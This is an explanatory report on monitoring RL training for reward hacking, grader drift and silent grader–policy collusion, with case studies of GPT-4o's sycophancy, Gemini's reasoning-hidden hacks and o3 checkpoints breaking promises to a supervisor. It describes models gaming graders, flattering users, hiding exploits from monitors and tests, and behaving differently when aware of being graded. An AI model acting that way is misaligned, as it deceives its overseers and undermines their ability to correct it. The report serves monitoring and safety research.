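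Leaving out unscored answers can be just as misleading. Suppose a grader accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and later gives no readable verdict on 200 of the 400 it used to reject. The pass rate among scored answers rises from 60% to 75%, even though the answers are no better. Missing scores are often not random. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges on an AI dental coach and found that missing scores clustered in certain judges and metrics and, for one judge, in longer prompts. Rerunning the local judges produced the same gaps.

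Developers should log the share of unscored outputs at every checkpoint. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) queries the judge again after an invalid verdict and gives no reward if every reply is invalid. Developers should also count technical failures separately, because such failures can look like a change in quality. In the original runs of *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a network failure counted as a score of 0, so an outage would have lowered the approval rate.

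#### Agreement only on the tuning set

A judge may agree with human labels only on the examples that developers used to adjust it. For example, the code-quality judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* fell from 80% to 51.9% agreement. Even this understates the drop, because the second figure includes the 15 directories used for tuning. Without them, the judge matched human labels on 16 of 39 directories, or 41%.

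Part of this drop could come from the labels rather than the judge. People labelled the 15 directories, but a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39, so the labelling standard changed along with the code. A fair test would use the same source of labels for both sets.

### How abruptly exploitation begins

Checks made too far apart can miss a rare shortcut becoming dominant. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured this change by adding known biases to a judge. The reward was a normal judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or praise of the answer itself. The normal score stayed available for comparison. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two datasets,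 VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench.

Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated its onset to the first step at which the bonus had raised the average reward by a set amount and the shortcut was common among high-scoring answers. They repeated this with 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the shortcut during the first 60 steps in good answers divided by the odds in poor ones.

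| Dataset and shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Shortcuts that tended to accompany good answers appeared earlier, probably because training reinforced both together. In every run except the one with the format bias, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset, however late it appeared. The format may have spread more slowly because it was harder for the model to produce, even on request. A run that looks clean for 450 steps can therefore change substantially before a check at step 550.

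#### Finding the onset from the log

The same study tested whether AI systems could locate the onset without seeing the normal judge's score or the bonus. The best agent compared early and late outputs, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, measured how often the shortcut appeared, and then searched the steps where it became common. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general-purpose coding agents.

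Simpler monitors read three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. They missed three of the six cases, and showing them the reward did not help. A single answer with a friendly closing looks normal, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every high-scoring answer has one. People reading logs can use the agent's method, but they need to include checkpoints between the first and last. An early version of the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed one onset at step 631 instead of 116.

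All six test cases contained exploitation, so these results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The judges also did not change during training. The shortcuts were visible in the text, and a plausible wrong fact would be harder to find this way.

### Setting an alarm threshold

All of these measurements fluctuate even in a healthy run, so the alarm threshold should be set using runs known to be clean. A clean run uses the same model, prompts, length and schedule of checks as the monitored run, but takes its reward from a source the policy cannot easily exploit, such as an answer key. The policy should really improve during the clean run, or the alarm will go off whenever training succeeds. Wang included two runs of this kind for each policy. For tasks without an answer key, a developer can use a similar task that has one, although the threshold may not transfer exactly.

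The developer sets the threshold at the highest value that the measurement reaches at any check in any clean run. If the runs are comparable, a further clean run will exceed a threshold set from *n* earlier ones with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Three clean runs therefore give a false-alarm rate of 25% per run, nine give 10%, and nineteen give 5%. A developer who watches several measurements at once needs a stricter threshold for each.

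Using the highest value matters because every check is another chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Li found that a common test, repeated after every new anchor score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A standard change detector with a threshold set on 60 clean streams raised false alarms on only 8% of unchanged streams, but it detected the Gemini replacement in only 8% of runs. Developers should therefore test a threshold on runs with a planted fault as well as on clean ones.

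Setting thresholds from clean training runs is expensive. Chen and colleagues instead take their initial thresholds from the first 50 steps of policy training and later adjust some of them. But early fluctuations may not represent normal behaviour later in training, and repeatedly adjusting thresholds can let a slow drift go undetected.

Li's method detects grader drift on an anchor set without clean runs by treating each re-scored answer as a bet that the grader has changed. Suppose the original grader accepted 20% of the wrong answers in the anchor set. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and re-scores one of these wrong answers at a time, chosen at random. Each acceptance by the current grader multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each rejection multiplies it by 0.8. If the grader has not changed, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow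 on average. The chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. If the grader now accepts 60% of these answers, the stake typically reaches 20 after about a dozen re-scorings. An alarm for answer drift still requires fresh labels and a threshold from clean runs.

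## Reports from deployed systems

Developers of commercial models rarely publish the records needed to audit for silent collusion, and they publish little about whether they update their graders during training. Their reports on deployed systems therefore show related failures more often than collusion itself, but they do show how a company's own checks performed on a real product.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

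On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, then published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

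OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

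Testing new signals separately can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.20 lower than a frank one, and two new signals each score it 0.15 higher. With either new signal alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.05 lower overall, but with both it scores 0.10 higher, and training starts to favour it.

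Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

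#### Did the rewards and the evaluations share a blind spot?

The A/B test probably shared a weakness with the new reward. OpenAI says the measures it uses in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A user who enjoys flattery may give it a thumbs-up both in the data behind the reward and in the test of the finished model. The test then works like a frozen judge with the same weakness as the training grader. The offline evaluations failed because they did not measure sycophancy.

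The published evidence does not establish whether this was silent collusion. Neither of OpenAI's posts explains whether a reward model learned from the thumbs ratings, or whether OpenAI updated any grader while the policy trained. The posts also contain no reward curves and no scores from the old and new reward signals on the same answers. The published facts fit a simpler explanation, that OpenAI changed the mix of rewards before training and the policy then learned to satisfy the new mix. Scoring stored answers from before and after the update with both mixes would show how much of the change in scores came from the new mix and how much from the policy.

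If the update had stayed in use, however, it could have led to a slower kind of joint training, because ratings of its flattering answers could have entered the reward for the next version. Users who liked those answers would have supplied the labels, while those who disliked them might have stopped rating answers or stopped using the system.

OpenAI found the problem by monitoring early use and feedback for two days after the release. It has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good. Those evaluations will cover the fault OpenAI now knows about. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, in 2026, limited internal use of another model, built for long-running tasks, again exposed failures that existing pre-release evaluations had missed.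 The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also hide a fault from a check that used to find it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the reasoning the model writes while working towards an answer. The run did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

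During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

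A monitor, like a human reviewer, can report fewer faults either because there are fewer or because it catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, and the number rose in line with the solution features, to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. Although the model would have been hacking more often, a developer who counted openly discussed hacks would have seen a 10% drop, and one who counted hacking-related words would have seen a 61% drop.

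The penalty allowed this because a model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. Only the first is an improvement, but both earn the same reward. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google's account does not describe a grader trained jointly with the policy, so this is not silent collusion as defined here. It most closely resembles answer drift, because the policy's outputs moved towards ones the penalty no longer caught. Google could see this because it also examined the solutions, which still showed signs of hacking when the reasoning did not mention it. A developer who looks for collusion by reading a policy's reasoning needs a similar second measurement and should keep the reasoning out of the reward.

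### Does the policy follow its grader?

A policy that has learned to work out what its grader accepts could exploit a new weakness soon after joint training creates it. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a way to measure a tendency of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot measure this well, because a model that serves the grader acts the same way as one that serves the developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

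The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, a technique that Anthropic also used in its auditing game. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then worked on the same coding tasks, and the researchers computed

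grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when users prefer them)

If one copy used comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. Other versions of the experiment replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, and replaced comprehensions with other coding style choices.

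The two preferences must conflict because, in preliminary experiments where the documents described only one party's preference, the models inferred that the other parties shared it. The documents also did not show AI models following a preference, since the trained copies might simply have imitated them. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluator wants to see.

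To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. They also measured models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. For one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' own summary, a second cheating model changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

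#### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upward during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as holding opposite views on whether honesty or completing the task mattered more. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

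| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a completed task. If such a model recognised an audit as a test of honesty, the audit could give a very misleading result.

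These were training checkpoints, not the released o3, and the results apply only to the kinds of task tested. Højmark and colleagues also could not rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party. The study did not examine a grader that changed during training or measure whether any grader accepted wrong answers. Silent collusion also does not require reward-seeking. The measurement could still be useful in joint training if developers repeated it at several checkpoints, because a growing gap would be a reason to test the grader more often.

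#### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Højmark and colleagues also collect related findings from *system cards*, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. Using a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

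Some of the reward therefore depended on the model's awareness of being graded. The model may have been exploiting the grader's errors, or it may have used its knowledge of the grader to present correct answers in the expected form. A developer could distinguish these explanations by checking whether accuracy on a hidden answer key falls along with the reward.

### Who grades and audits the models

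Developers disclose more about how they audit models than about the graders that train them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude models. Claude may overlook the same problems as the models under assessment, and it is reviewing an argument written by the company that trained it.

Anthropic also has AI systems examine transcripts from its behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. The judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If the judge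 is itself a Claude model, judges' bias towards related models could affect these scores. The investigator's tools give the judge evidence that the policy's text does not contain, but they do not make the judge independent.

OpenAI and Google have used related models as monitors or judges in research. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to check o3-mini's written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. In the debate experiments at Google DeepMind, a small Gemini model supplied the reward for a larger one. Neither case shows which graders the companies use to train the models they release.

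An audit also loses independence when its results feed back into training. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report has a section on how early alignment evaluations influenced training, which helps readers judge the later results.

#### Checks by outside groups

The most common independent checks test a model's abilities or its behaviour in selected situations. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested how far Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own assessment. That agreement did not extend to alignment, where Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the system card for Mythos 5.2 also includes a METR report on capabilities. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers external testing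 for cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Two outside assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more relevant to the problem of unreliable graders. Apollo Research tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with earlier models and pre-release checkpoints. METR found that the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. These assessments are useful evidence about the finished policy, but they cannot show whether the training grader had become more lenient or had rewarded similar cheating.

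Answering that would require outsiders to examine the training run. Apollo Research has called for third-party assessments of training runs. Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper appeared in December alongside the announcement of a pilot with OpenAI "towards embedded evaluations". To test for silent collusion, outside assessors would need copies of the grader saved at several checkpoints and the outputs it scored at each one.
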